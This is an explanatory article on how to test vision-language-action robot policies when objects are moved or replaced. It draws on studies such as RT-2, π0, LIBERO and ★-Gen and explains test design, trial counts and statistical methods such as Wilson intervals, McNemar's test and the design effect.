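# Testing vision-language-action robot policies on new object positions and new objects

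## What is a vision-language-action policy, and why might it fail when objects change?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge in the pot", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model, a neural network trained on web data to connect pictures with text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind introduced the name in 2023 with its RT-2 policy. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the approach and the name soon became standard in the industry.

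Outside the laboratory, a robot seldom finds things as they were during training. A sponge may be at the other end of the counter, or someone may have replaced it with one of a different colour and shape. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports that earlier evaluations found performance losses of 20% to 70% with new objects, layouts or camera viewpoints. That range is too wide to be useful for planning. Following a policy through one task helps show where such losses could come from.

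### One task, step by step

Zhang and colleagues used ALOHA Mobile, a robot with two arms on a shared base, for the sponge task. A pot with a lid and two other objects are on the table, and the instruction specifies which of the two to put in the pot. The robot has to take off the lid with its left gripper, pick up the sponge with its right, carry it over the pot and let go.

At each decision, the policy receives images from three cameras (one above the table and one on each wrist), the text of the instruction, and the current joint readings of both arms, and it outputs motor commands. It never has to output the sponge's coordinates, so a tester must infer from the arm's movements whether the policy has located the sponge.

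*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) returned one action at a time as a string of eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, six for the shift and rotation of the gripper, and one for how far it opens. It divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps so that a language model could write movements the way it writes words. The largest version produced only one to three actions a second.

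Newer policies output an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions. In π0 ("pi-zero"), from the American company Physical Intelligence, a chunk holds 50 actions. At the top control rate of 50 actions a second, that is one second of movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, produce the chunk by a method called flow matching. The computation starts from random numbers A and repeats one small correction ten times:

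A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here o stands for the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and v is the direction of change the network has learned to compute. After ten corrections, the random numbers have become a movement that suits the situation. The robot carries out all or just the first part of the chunk, and then the policy computes the next chunk using new camera images.

A trial is one attempt at the task from one starting scene. Zhang and colleagues count it as a success if the correct item ends up in the pot, and as a failure if time runs out or a safety stop ends the attempt. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Their study normally runs 50 trials for each policy, task and condition. Partial progress earns no credit, so a robot that removes the lid, grasps the sponge and drops it beside the pot scores the same as one that never moves.

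### Training by imitation

A policy like π0 is trained in three stages. In the first, a vision-language model is trained on web data. π0 uses PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters. Black and colleagues added a network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which produces the movements. In the second stage, they trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, from 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, together with a public collection from 22 robots. The last stage, fine-tuning, adapts the policy to a particular robot and job with a much smaller set of demonstrations.

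A demonstration is a recorded example of the task being done. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for the sponge task by teleoperation, with a person steering the arms, and 200 for folding a pair of shorts. Many simulated tasks come with 50. Commercial users work in much the same way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers collect demonstrations, train the policy, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next.

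Learning from demonstrations goes by the name of imitation learning. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write the policy as a probability distribution π(a | h, c) over the next run of actions a, given the history h of what the robot has observed and done and the task context c, here the instruction. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the average of

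log π(a | h, c)

over all demonstrated actions as large as possible. In words, the policy should give high probability to what the person did in the same situation.

This formula does not refer to the sponge being in the pot or specify which image features the policy should rely on. If the sponge lay in the same small patch of table in all 100 demonstrations, a policy that reaches for that patch would fit the data about as well as one that reaches for the sponge.

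### Why small errors grow

Suppose the right gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of the sponge, whereas in the demonstrations it arrived over the sponge and closed. If no demonstration shows how to recover from that position, the policy has to extrapolate to produce the next chunk, and a poor extrapolation moves the arm even further from anything the person demonstrated. Zhang and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, in which the policy's errors lead to states that the expert's data never contained, and the errors compound.

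A modest loss of accuracy at each step can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. For example, a 20-second task takes 20 one-second chunks. If each chunk has a 0.99 probability of keeping the arm within familiar states, independently of the others, and the policy never recovers after leaving them, it finishes the task in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of trials. With a probability of 0.95 per chunk, it finishes in about 36%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real policies sometimes recover and real errors are not independent.

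Chunking is partly a response to this problem. Twenty seconds at 50 actions a second is 1,000 actions, and a policy that decides once per 50-action chunk has only 20 occasions to drift, rather than 1,000. However, the robot then reacts to new pictures less often. Another remedy is to record corrections during training, as DAgger does. Black and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on clean demonstrations does not learn how to recover from mistakes, because those demonstrations contain few of them. They rely on the larger and messier pretraining data for examples of recovery.

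Moving the sponge can put the policy outside the demonstrated states before it has made any error, and the arm must then follow a path that no demonstration contains. If a new sponge is put in the old place, the path up to the grasp can stay the same, but the camera images change, the grip may have to change with the object's shape and stiffness, and the policy must still connect the word "sponge" with something it has never handled. Testers call moving the object a spatial shift and replacing it with a new object of a known kind an instance shift.

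### What RT-2 promised

The argument for VLA policies concerns the second of these problems. No laboratory can record demonstrations with every sponge, but the web has pictures of most kinds, with accompanying text. If what a policy learns from these pictures and text carries over to action, it needs demonstrations only to learn the movement.

Brohan and colleagues tested this idea with demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen, about 130,000 of them by Understanding AI's count. They trained two large vision-language models on these demonstrations while continuing to train them on the original web data. They then compared the resulting policies, two versions of RT-2, with RT-1, an earlier policy that was not built on such a model. On tasks from the training set, the policies performed about equally, with RT-1 succeeding in 92% of trials and the two versions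 of RT-2 in 91% and 93%. On new objects, backgrounds and environments, RT-1 averaged 32% and both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%. For easier new objects, such as a banana or a pear, RT-1 succeeded in 31% of trials and the RT-2 versions in 70% and 84%. For harder ones, including an egg separator and several toys, RT-1 succeeded in 43% and the RT-2 versions in 62% and 76%. With RT-2, the robot could also move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data.

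RT-1 has 35 million parameters and the two versions of RT-2 have 12 and 55 billion, so size could account for some of the gap. To test this, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on robot data. It averaged 9% success under new conditions, against 42% for the same network starting from web-trained weights. This is good evidence that web training matters, but weaker evidence that it helps with generalisation in particular. The comparison left out familiar tasks, and the network trained from scratch may have failed to learn those too.

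Brohan and colleagues did not expect web data to teach RT-2 new movements, and they found that it did not. RT-2 was poor at grasping objects by a particular part, such as a handle. In a separate pushing task, a smaller version of RT-2 moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table. The experiments also did not isolate the effect of position, because even the tests on familiar tasks varied where the objects stood. The results therefore support the hope that web data helps with new objects much more than the hope that it helps with new positions.

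### The policies that recur in the tests

A small group of policies recurs in later experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared four of them on a real robot. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 alongside simpler baselines in *MESA*, a simulated benchmark.

| Policy | Description |
|---|---|
| ACT | Takes images but no instruction, and learns a single task from scratch. Strictly it is not a VLA policy, which makes it a useful point of comparison. |
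| OpenVLA | Open policy with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on nearly a million demonstrations. It runs at only 3 to 5 decisions a second. |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA with a fine-tuning method that outputs a whole chunk at once, as continuous values. |
| RDT-1B | Policy with 1 billion parameters for two-armed robots. It generates movements by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence's flow-matching policy, with 3.3 billion parameters. |
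| π0-FAST | Variant of π0 that encodes movements as discrete tokens and predicts them one after another. |
| π0.5 | Successor to π0 that also uses a short text for the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door. |
| SmolVLA | Compact flow-matching policy with 450 million parameters. |
| GR00T-N1.6 | NVIDIA's policy, built on a vision-language model called Cosmos. |

The makers of several of these policies now have better ones. Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π0.6 and, in April 2026, with π0.7. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy of about 5 billion parameters that can take, in addition to an instruction, generated images of how the scene should look a moment later and labels for the speed and quality of the work. They report that it performs some dexterous tasks without fine-tuning for them.

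Outside testers mostly work with older policies. Physical Intelligence has released π0 and π0.5 openly, but its latest models are available through a hosted service, whose trial phase it announced on 13 October 2026. Generalist, another robotics start-up, opened a waiting list for a similar service the same day, and Google had kept one for over a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Wilcox and colleagues still used π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 as their pretrained VLA baselines in 2026, so results for those four still fairly represent what researchers can run themselves. ACT, OpenVLA and RDT-1B date from 2023 and 2024, so a failure in one of them is weak evidence that a newer policy like π0.7 would also fail.

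### LIBERO, the usual simulated test

Many published success rates for these policies come from LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm on a table or in a kitchen. Each task comes with 50 teleoperated demonstrations. The simulator checks success automatically by testing whether a condition such as "the bowl is on the plate" is true.

The LIBERO tasks fall into four suites. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their position. In one task listed in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), the correct bowl is the one next to the ramekin. LIBERO-Object changes the item to pick up, for instance from ketchup to another grocery. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should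 do with them. These three suites have ten tasks each. The fourth, LIBERO-100, has a hundred tasks that mix all of these changes. Ten of its longer tasks form LIBERO-Long, and researchers often report results on those instead of the full hundred.

The LIBERO suite names "Spatial" and "Object" describe how the tasks within a suite differ from each other, not how the tests differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. Researchers who use it for VLA policies normally fine-tune on the demonstrations and then test on the same tasks with the same objects. A policy can therefore pass LIBERO-Object by handling only objects it was trained on, each in 50 demonstrations. The positions also vary little. *AxisGuide* (2026) documents that in LIBERO-Spatial, the demonstrations for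 each task place the target bowl near one typical region.

OpenVLA-OFT raised OpenVLA's score on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%, and Wilcox and colleagues put the best recent policies above 98%. They also classify LIBERO as having no controlled test sets outside the training conditions. A score of 98% therefore measures performance on known tasks, with known objects in roughly known places, and a policy can reach it by memorizing where an object such as a bowl is.

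## How do you build a test for a new position, a new object, or both?

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by a probability distribution over starting scenes, an instruction, and a function that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To test a policy on a moved or replaced object, the tester changes the distribution of starting scenes and keeps the standard of success the same.

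For the sponge task, let x be the sponge's position and o the particular sponge. The rest of the scene stays the same. In the demonstrations, x followed a distribution P and o came from a set O. The tester needs a second distribution P′ that covers new positions and a second set O′ of sponges not in O. Pairing either distribution with either set gives four tests.

| | Sponges from the demonstrations (O) | New sponges (O′) |
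|---|---|---|
| Positions as in the demonstrations (P) | In-distribution (ID) test | Instance shift |
| New positions (P′) | Spatial shift | Combined shift |

The success rate on each test is an average over the scenes drawn from its distribution, so "80% on new positions" means little until the tester specifies which positions were used and how often each came up. Zhang and colleagues count new placements, poses and layouts of the same objects as a spatial shift, so a test of new positions can include turning the sponge by 90 degrees.

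### Four ways to move an object

Suppose a person recorded 100 demonstrations with the sponge somewhere in a square 20 cm wide. The easiest test draws new random positions from the same square. Hardly any of them will exactly repeat a demonstration, but they all follow the distribution P, so this is still an ID test. It is easy because each new position is usually close to a demonstrated one. If the demonstrations formed an even grid with 2 cm spacing, no test position would be more than about 1.4 cm from one of them.

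A tester can instead widen the square, say to 40 cm around the same centre. One in four random positions then still falls inside the old square, which can inflate the score for new positions. For example, a policy that succeeds in 80% of trials inside the old square and 40% outside it would score 50% overall. The tester can avoid this by reporting the success rate in the outer ring separately.

Holding out a region of the table removes the overlap between training and test positions. The demonstrations avoid that region, and the tester places the sponge there in every trial. Wilcox and colleagues do this with the two halves of a simulated table. In *H-VLA*, a study of a policy from Samsung, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept their test positions out of the fine-tuning data for a real two-armed robot. Excluding only the test positions guarantees less than excluding a region, because a demonstrated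 position could still be a centimetre away, so it helps to report the distance to the nearest one. With two arms, moving the object a long way may also change which arm has to act. Gao and colleagues list this as a separate form of generalisation, called Symmetry.

The last option uses only familiar places and is the hardest for a policy that relies on memory. Suppose the sponge was always on the left and a cup always on the right in the demonstrations, and the tester swaps them. The training data contain both objects and both places, but never the sponge on the right or the cup on the left. LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, swaps positions this way, and other experiments leave chosen pairs of object and region out of training.

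Only the held-out region and the new pairing put every trial outside the training distribution, and they test different abilities. In a held-out region, a policy can locate the sponge correctly and still fail because no demonstration contains a reach to that region. After a swap, the demonstrations contain a reach to the right-hand side, so a failure more likely means the policy went to the wrong object.

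### New instance or new category?

If the replacement is a kind of object that the robot data do not contain, the change is a category shift rather than an instance shift. The two are easy to separate in simulation. Wilcox and colleagues use a library of 2,509 object models in 153 categories. Their instance test uses new models from categories seen in training, while their category test uses categories that never occur in training.

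Whether an object counts as a new instance or a new category depends on how the category is defined. If a toy donut replaces the sponge, it is a new instance of "soft thing that fits in the pot" but a new category if the category is "sponge". Published tests differ on where they draw the line. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a report on a policy of that name, classifies unseen grapes and an unseen lemon as instance generalisation in a table-cleaning task. That is reasonable if the category is fruit, but wrong if grapes are their own category. Gao and colleagues replaced a plate with a red bowl, kept the instruction "put plate in sink", and classified the bowl as a plate with a changed shape.

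One workable rule classifies a new object by the noun in the training instruction. If that noun still fits the object, the change is an instance shift. If the tester needs a noun that the robot data never used, it is a category shift. By this rule, the donut and the bowl are both category shifts. The result depends on how broad the noun is, so readers still need a list or photographs of the objects to judge a claim about "new instances".

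It would be better to measure how different a new object is from the old ones. Gao and colleagues considered this but decided against it because such a measure is hard to define. For later work, they suggest comparing numerical representations of the images, or the timing and shape of the movements.

### What changes: the picture, the words or the movement

Moving a sponge tests a policy differently from replacing it with a new one. ★-Gen ("star-gen"), a taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, distinguishes such changes by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the distribution of initial camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if an expert would have to act differently to do the task. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven possible combinations. Within them, the taxonomy lists 22 narrower "axes" of generalisation, five of which cover most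 changes to the sponge task.

| Change | ★-Gen axis | New picture | New instruction | New movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sponge, 10 cm to the left | Object Poses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same shape, different colour | Visual Task Object | Yes | No | No |
| Smaller or thicker sponge | Morphed Objects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue sponge, after training on "the yellow sponge" | New Object Property | Yes | Yes | No |
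| Toy donut, which the instruction names | New Object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A moved object requires a new movement. An instance shift may change only the camera image, or it may also change the grip the robot needs, so it has no single place in the table. Two laboratories can therefore both report a success rate on "new instances" even though they tested different abilities.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot. They fine-tuned three policies for a robot in a toy kitchen: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA (1 billion parameters), and a third-party reimplementation of π0. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and putting a knife on a plate, with five trials per task and condition. The following results show successes out of ten for these two tasks combined.

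| Condition | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 (reimplementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scene | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Plate in a new colour | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Baby carrot or smaller knife | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball for the carrot, pizza for the knife | 1 | 3 | 1 |

MiniVLA and π0 did almost as well when the plate changed colour, but all three policies nearly always failed with a smaller carrot or knife. Part of the difference may come from which object changed, since the robot has to grasp the carrot but only has to put something on the plate. The last two rows also show that a new category need not be harder than a new instance of a familiar one, since the policies did no better with the baby carrot and small knife than with a ball and a pizza. Ten trials per cell are too few to rank conditions with such similar results, but every policy did much worse under them than in the unchanged scene.

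### The two-by-two design

Measuring the spatial and instance shifts separately leaves open what happens when both occur in the same trial, which is the usual situation in a new kitchen. The way to find out is to run all four tests from the first table and compute the interaction:

I = s(both) − s(position) − s(instance) + s(ID)

Here s is the success rate on each test. Suppose it is 80% on the ID test, 60% with new positions, 70% with new instances and 50% with both. Then I = 50 − 60 − 70 + 80 = 0. Moving the sponge lowers the success rate by 20 points, replacing it lowers the rate by 10, and doing both lowers it by 30, which is the sum of the two separate drops. If the combined rate is 30% instead, I = 30 − 60 − 70 + 80 = −20, which means the two changes together lower the success rate by 20 points more than that sum.

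A negative interaction would make sense if a policy could find the sponge either by reaching for the remembered place or by recognizing its familiar look. The first method is enough for a new sponge in the old place, and the second can work for the old sponge in a new place, but neither works when both the sponge and the place are new. An instance test in the old positions can therefore overstate how well a policy recognizes new objects, because the policy may succeed without recognizing them. A positive interaction would arise if the two changes tended to cause failures in the same trials, since a trial can fail only once.

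However, what counts as "no interaction" depends on how you assume the two changes combine. The formula above adds the losses, which gives 60 + 70 − 80 = 50% for the combined test. One could equally assume that each change preserves a fixed share of the successes. New positions preserve 60/80, or 75%, and new instances preserve 70/80, or 87.5%, so the predicted result is 80 × 0.75 × 0.875 = 52.5%.

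The 2.5-point difference between the two predictions hardly matters here, since a combined rate of 30% is far below both. The choice of baseline matters more when the separate losses are large. With success rates of 80% on the ID test, 30% with new positions and 40% with new instances, the additive baseline predicts −10%, which is impossible, and the multiplicative baseline predicts 15%. An observed rate of 5% would be above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one. Readers can't see this if a study reports only I, so they need all four success rates.

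Few studies test all four combinations of old and new objects and positions. Zhang and colleagues ran an in-distribution test, a test with new positions, and a test that changed both object instance and position, but they did not test new instances in the old positions. Their results can show that changing both is harder than changing position alone, but not whether the new objects would have caused the same loss in performance at the old positions.

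Gao and colleagues ran a similar complete grid, with a lower table in place of a new object. For OpenVLA, the carrot task gave 3 successes out of 5 in the unchanged scene, 2 with the carrot moved, 2 with the lower table and 3 with both, so I = +40 points. The knife task gave 5, 3, 3 and 0 in the same order, so I = −20 points. The opposite signs probably mean very little, because with five trials per cell, one more or one fewer success shifts I by 20 points.

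### Matched tasks and shared starting scenes

The four rates are comparable only if nothing else differs between the tests. Wilcox and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials on their single-arm ID suite and 68.6% on their spatial suite. The spatial rate may be higher because the tasks were easier, not because moving the objects helped, since the spatial suite has only 10 tasks and the ID suite has 70. Matched tasks avoid this problem by pairing each shifted task with an ID task that differs only in the factor under test. When Wilcox and colleagues compared each shifted task with its ID counterpart, the policies generally did worse after the shift.

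Several other recent tests do not allow such a comparison:

- *Qwen-VLA* measures instance generalisation on two tasks and position generalisation on two different ones, so the difference between the two results could come from the tasks.
- *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a real-robot test that changes the scene, the object instances and the instructions compared with its ID test. One of its tasks combines a cluttered table with instructions about left and right.
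- Peng and colleagues changed only the placement of objects in their position test, but their "scene/object" test combines new backgrounds with new target objects. A drop there could come from either.

Tests like these, which change several things at once, can still be useful as a rough check before deployment, where many things also change together. But an engineer can't tell from the results whether to record demonstrations with more objects or with more backgrounds.

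Policies being compared should also face the same starting scenes. If each policy gets its own random draws, one may happen to get more sponges near the edge of the table. Wilcox and colleagues therefore generate a fixed set of starting states and use it for every policy. RLinf's *ManiSkill OOD Evaluation*, the manual for a test in the ManiSkill simulator, identifies each trial by a number that fixes the object, the plate and their pose, so another laboratory can repeat the scene. The task is to put a carrot on a plate, with separate scenes for changed positions, unseen carrots and unseen plates. The manual lists the "test" set of objects for all of its shifted scenes, including the one for positions, so anyone who wants a purely spatial shift should check which carrots are in that set.

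On a real robot, a person has to put every object back by hand. Gao and colleagues kept variation in the starting scene as small as they could and changed only the factor under test, and Zhang and colleagues kept the lighting constant and used a plain white tabletop. These controls help isolate the effect of that factor, but the result then applies to a very narrow range of scenes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reimplemented π0 succeeded in all five trials with the knife moved to the right but in only one of five with the knife raised on a block. Either condition alone would have given a misleading picture of how that policy handles new positions, so a claim about positions in general requires testing many of them.

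The test must also require the policy to use the instruction. If the sponge is the only loose object on the table, a policy can pass an instance test by picking up whatever is there, without connecting the word "sponge" to the new object. Distractors, extra objects that could also be the target, prevent this. Wilcox and colleagues place them so that every scene contains several plausible pairs of object and destination. Gao and colleagues get a similar effect by using one starting scene for two tasks. The scene contains both a carrot and a knife, and only the instruction determines which one belongs on the plate. The distractors should be equally numerous and equally confusing in the ID and shifted tests, so that they don't introduce a second change.

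### Unseen in which data?

All of these definitions compare the test scenes with the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. But a VLA policy has also learned from pretraining data, and testers often can't find out what that data contained. π0's pretraining data, for example, includes Physical Intelligence's own recordings. A green sponge on the left side of a table may be absent from the fine-tuning data but common in the pretraining data.

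Even when the training data are public, it can be hard to confirm that a test scene is new. Wilcox and colleagues point out that DROID, a large open collection of robot demonstrations, is so big and so poorly catalogued that it is hard to build a scene guaranteed to be absent from it. Gao and colleagues add that the parts of a scene can be scattered across a dataset. An object may be missing from every recording made at one sink and still appear in recordings made elsewhere. To be confident that a scene is unseen, a tester would have to compare it with every task in the data on every relevant factor, and most of the labels needed for that comparison do not exist.

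They drop the claim about pretraining. Instead, they record a small number of new demonstrations of each base task, fine-tune the policy on these together with its earlier robot data, and define every shift relative to the base task, which gives "in-distribution" an exact meaning. They recommend choosing the changes without looking at the pretraining data, so that the choice does not favour a policy. Peng and colleagues also define their shifts relative to the fine-tuning data.

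This supports a statement such as "after these 50 demonstrations, moving the bottle lowers the success rate by 30 points", but not the statement that the policy can handle objects it has never encountered. Someone choosing a policy for a particular kitchen may not care about the difference, because prior experience with similar sponges is useful wherever it came from. But the difference matters a great deal when explaining why one policy does better than another. Peng and colleagues compared policies with very different amounts of robot pretraining, from 183,000 recorded trajectories for H-VLA to more than a million for π0 and π0.5. If the success rate of a policy with more pretraining drops less when the bottle changes, the policy may generalise better, or it may have already learned from a similar bottle.

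## How many trials and how many objects does a claim need?

The success rate in a test only estimates the rate a policy would reach over endless trials with scenes drawn the same way. On a real robot, ACT succeeded in 43 of 50 trials (86%) under one condition and 18 of 50 (36%) under another, but the true rates could be quite different from those observed.

### The range around a success rate

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For success rates, a good choice is the formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, uses in a survey of 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands. For s successes in n trials, the two limits are

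(2s + z² ± z · √(4s(n − s)/n + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, so z² is about 3.84. With 43 successes in 50 trials, this becomes (89.84 ± 10.36) / 107.68, or 74% to 93%. With 18 successes it becomes (39.84 ± 13.85) / 107.68, or 24% to 50%. The intervals are far apart, so ACT almost certainly did worse under the second condition. It is less clear how much worse. The observed difference is 50 points, with a margin of about 16 points either way.

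The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%, so a perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a policy that fails more than a quarter of the time.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test that runs through sunset, which breaks the second assumption because the lighting differs between early and late trials. The paper recommends writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting scenes before the first trial.

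The interval also applies only to the tested policy. Training the same network again from different random numbers could give a better or worse one. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of a control interface for mobile robots, trained each policy once, tested three saved versions in 20 trials per task, and reported the best. As the study notes, this biases the reported rates upward, and the Wilson intervals do not correct for it.

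### How many trials a difference takes

Small differences take far more trials to detect. A tester can work out the number in advance by choosing a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. With 80% power and separate trials for each policy, the number of trials per policy is about

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

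where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. For 87% and 85%, the bracket is 0.2406 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 4,700. At one minute per trial, the comparison would take the robot more than 150 hours. Telling 80% from 60% takes only about 80 trials per policy. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives a figure of about 356 for 60% against 70%, which is almost exactly what this formula gives.

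The same calculation applies to one policy under two conditions, such as an ID test and a spatial shift. The interaction I from the two-by-two design is harder to measure because it contains the random error of all four success rates. In the earlier example with a combined success rate of 30%, I was −20 points. With 50 trials per test, or 200 in total, the margin of error would be about ±25 points, which is too wide to establish that the interaction is real. Reducing the margin to ±10 points would take about 315 trials per test.

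### Running both policies from the same scenes

Some starting scenes are easier than others. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting scenes. One policy succeeded in 72% of trials and the other in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the scenes but mostly failed from a fourth.

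Shared starting scenes keep such differences from favouring one policy, and they also allow a more sensitive comparison, McNemar's test. Suppose policies A and B each make one attempt from the same 50 scenes, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 25 | 12 |
| A fails | 3 | 10 |

Policies A and B are each tried once in the same 50 scenes. A succeeds in 37 (74%) and B in 28 (56%). In 35 scenes both succeed or both fail, which doesn't help show which policy is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 15, where A alone succeeds in 12 and B alone in 3. If the policies were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these 15 scenes, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. An ordinary comparison of the two success rates, which ignores the pairing, gives about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, the difference is statistically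 significant only in the paired test.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the policies disagree. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference with 80% power, but this assumes that the policies disagree in 30% of scenes, a rate that the literature does not report. If the scene had no influence on the outcome, policies with success rates of 80% and 60% would disagree in 44% of scenes. The test would then need 84 pairs, and pairing would save no trials. For large differences, even 20 scenes can be enough. In *SuperSuit*, one way of encoding the arm's movements gave 8, 8 and 7 successes out of 20 at three stages of training, and another gave 1, 0 and 0. The difference was significant at all three stages under McNemar's test, even after a correction for testing three times.

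No scene can be repeated exactly on a real robot. To keep scenes similar, Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest marking the objects' positions or laying a reference image over the live camera picture. They also recommend alternating between the policies within one session, without telling the person running the trials which policy is active. That person places the objects and judges borderline cases, and knowing the policy could influence both. A written definition of success also helps. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two counted it as a failure and one as a success.

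Alternating between policies also protects the comparison from changes that nobody notices. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the scenes, but after the laboratory was reorganized, it failed in all eight trials from the same four. If the team had tested one policy before the reorganization and the other after, they could have mistaken the effect of the room for a difference between policies.

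### Why the number of objects matters

Suppose a tester buys ten new sponges and runs five trials with each. That makes 50 trials, but only ten sponges. If one of them is too slippery for the gripper, all five trials with it will probably fail, and the last four will add little to what the first one showed. The standard correction for such groups is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per object and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same object. If the choice of object makes no difference, ρ is 0. If the policy always succeeds with some objects and always fails with the others, ρ is 1. A value of about 0.5 would arise if the policy succeeded 85% of the time with half of the objects and 15% of the time with the rest.

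Dividing the number of trials by D gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With ten objects, five trials each and ρ = 0.5, D = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 trials are as informative as about 17 independent ones. If the policy succeeded in 35 of the 50, the Wilson interval would widen from 56–81% to 46–86%.

| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials | D (ρ = 0.5) | Effective trials |
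|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 1.5 | 33 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |

More trials with the same ten sponges soon stop helping. Even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 10/0.5 = 20 independent trials, whereas one trial with each of 50 sponges provides as much as 50. The objects must also be representative of those the claim covers, since 50 yellow sponges from one manufacturer are weak evidence about sponges in general.

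The same problem arises with positions. In the shirt-folding test, the policy with the 72% success rate succeeded in all 15 trials from three scenes and in 3 of 10 from the other two. That implies a ρ between 0.57 and 0.75 for starting scenes, depending on how the three successes were divided between those two scenes, so 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. But this is one policy on one task, and ρ for new objects could be quite different. A tester can estimate it only by running at least two trials with some of the objects and publishing the results for each object.

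This matters a great deal for a claim about "new instances", but not for a claim about only those ten sponges, for example if a factory uses no others. In Gao and colleagues' test of changed shapes, the ten trials per policy used one baby carrot and one small knife. The results show that the policies had trouble with those two objects, but we can't use them to estimate a success rate for small vegetables or small knives in general.

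### What evaluation papers recommend

Most published tests are small. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 70 have a reported trial count. Where reported, the number of real trials per task or condition is most often 10, and the median is 15. Forty papers report tests on unseen objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer.

Abuelsamen proposes the following minimum numbers, in most cases for each policy and task.

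| Claim | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Success rate to within 10 points | 100 real trials per condition |
| One policy is 20 points better than another | 57 matched pairs |
| Rough ranking of several shifts by their effect | 40 trials per shift |
| A particular shift lowers the success rate | 101 trials with the shift and 101 without |
| Rough success rate on new objects | 20 objects, 5 trials each |
| Success rate on new objects to within 10 points | 93 objects |

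The last figure, 93 objects, assumes the worst case, ρ = 1, in which each object counts as a single observation however many trials the robot makes with it. It therefore equals the number of independent trials that Wilson's formula gives for a margin of 10 points at a 50% success rate. If results varied more between trials with the same object, several trials per object would allow a smaller set of objects.

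Nobody has yet run the full protocol. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real trials for the matched comparison and the new objects alone. At a minute each, that is about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. Some groups already work on that scale. Abuelsamen reports that the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The policies were tested in random order, and the people running the trials didn't know which one they were testing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes reducing the work by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones.

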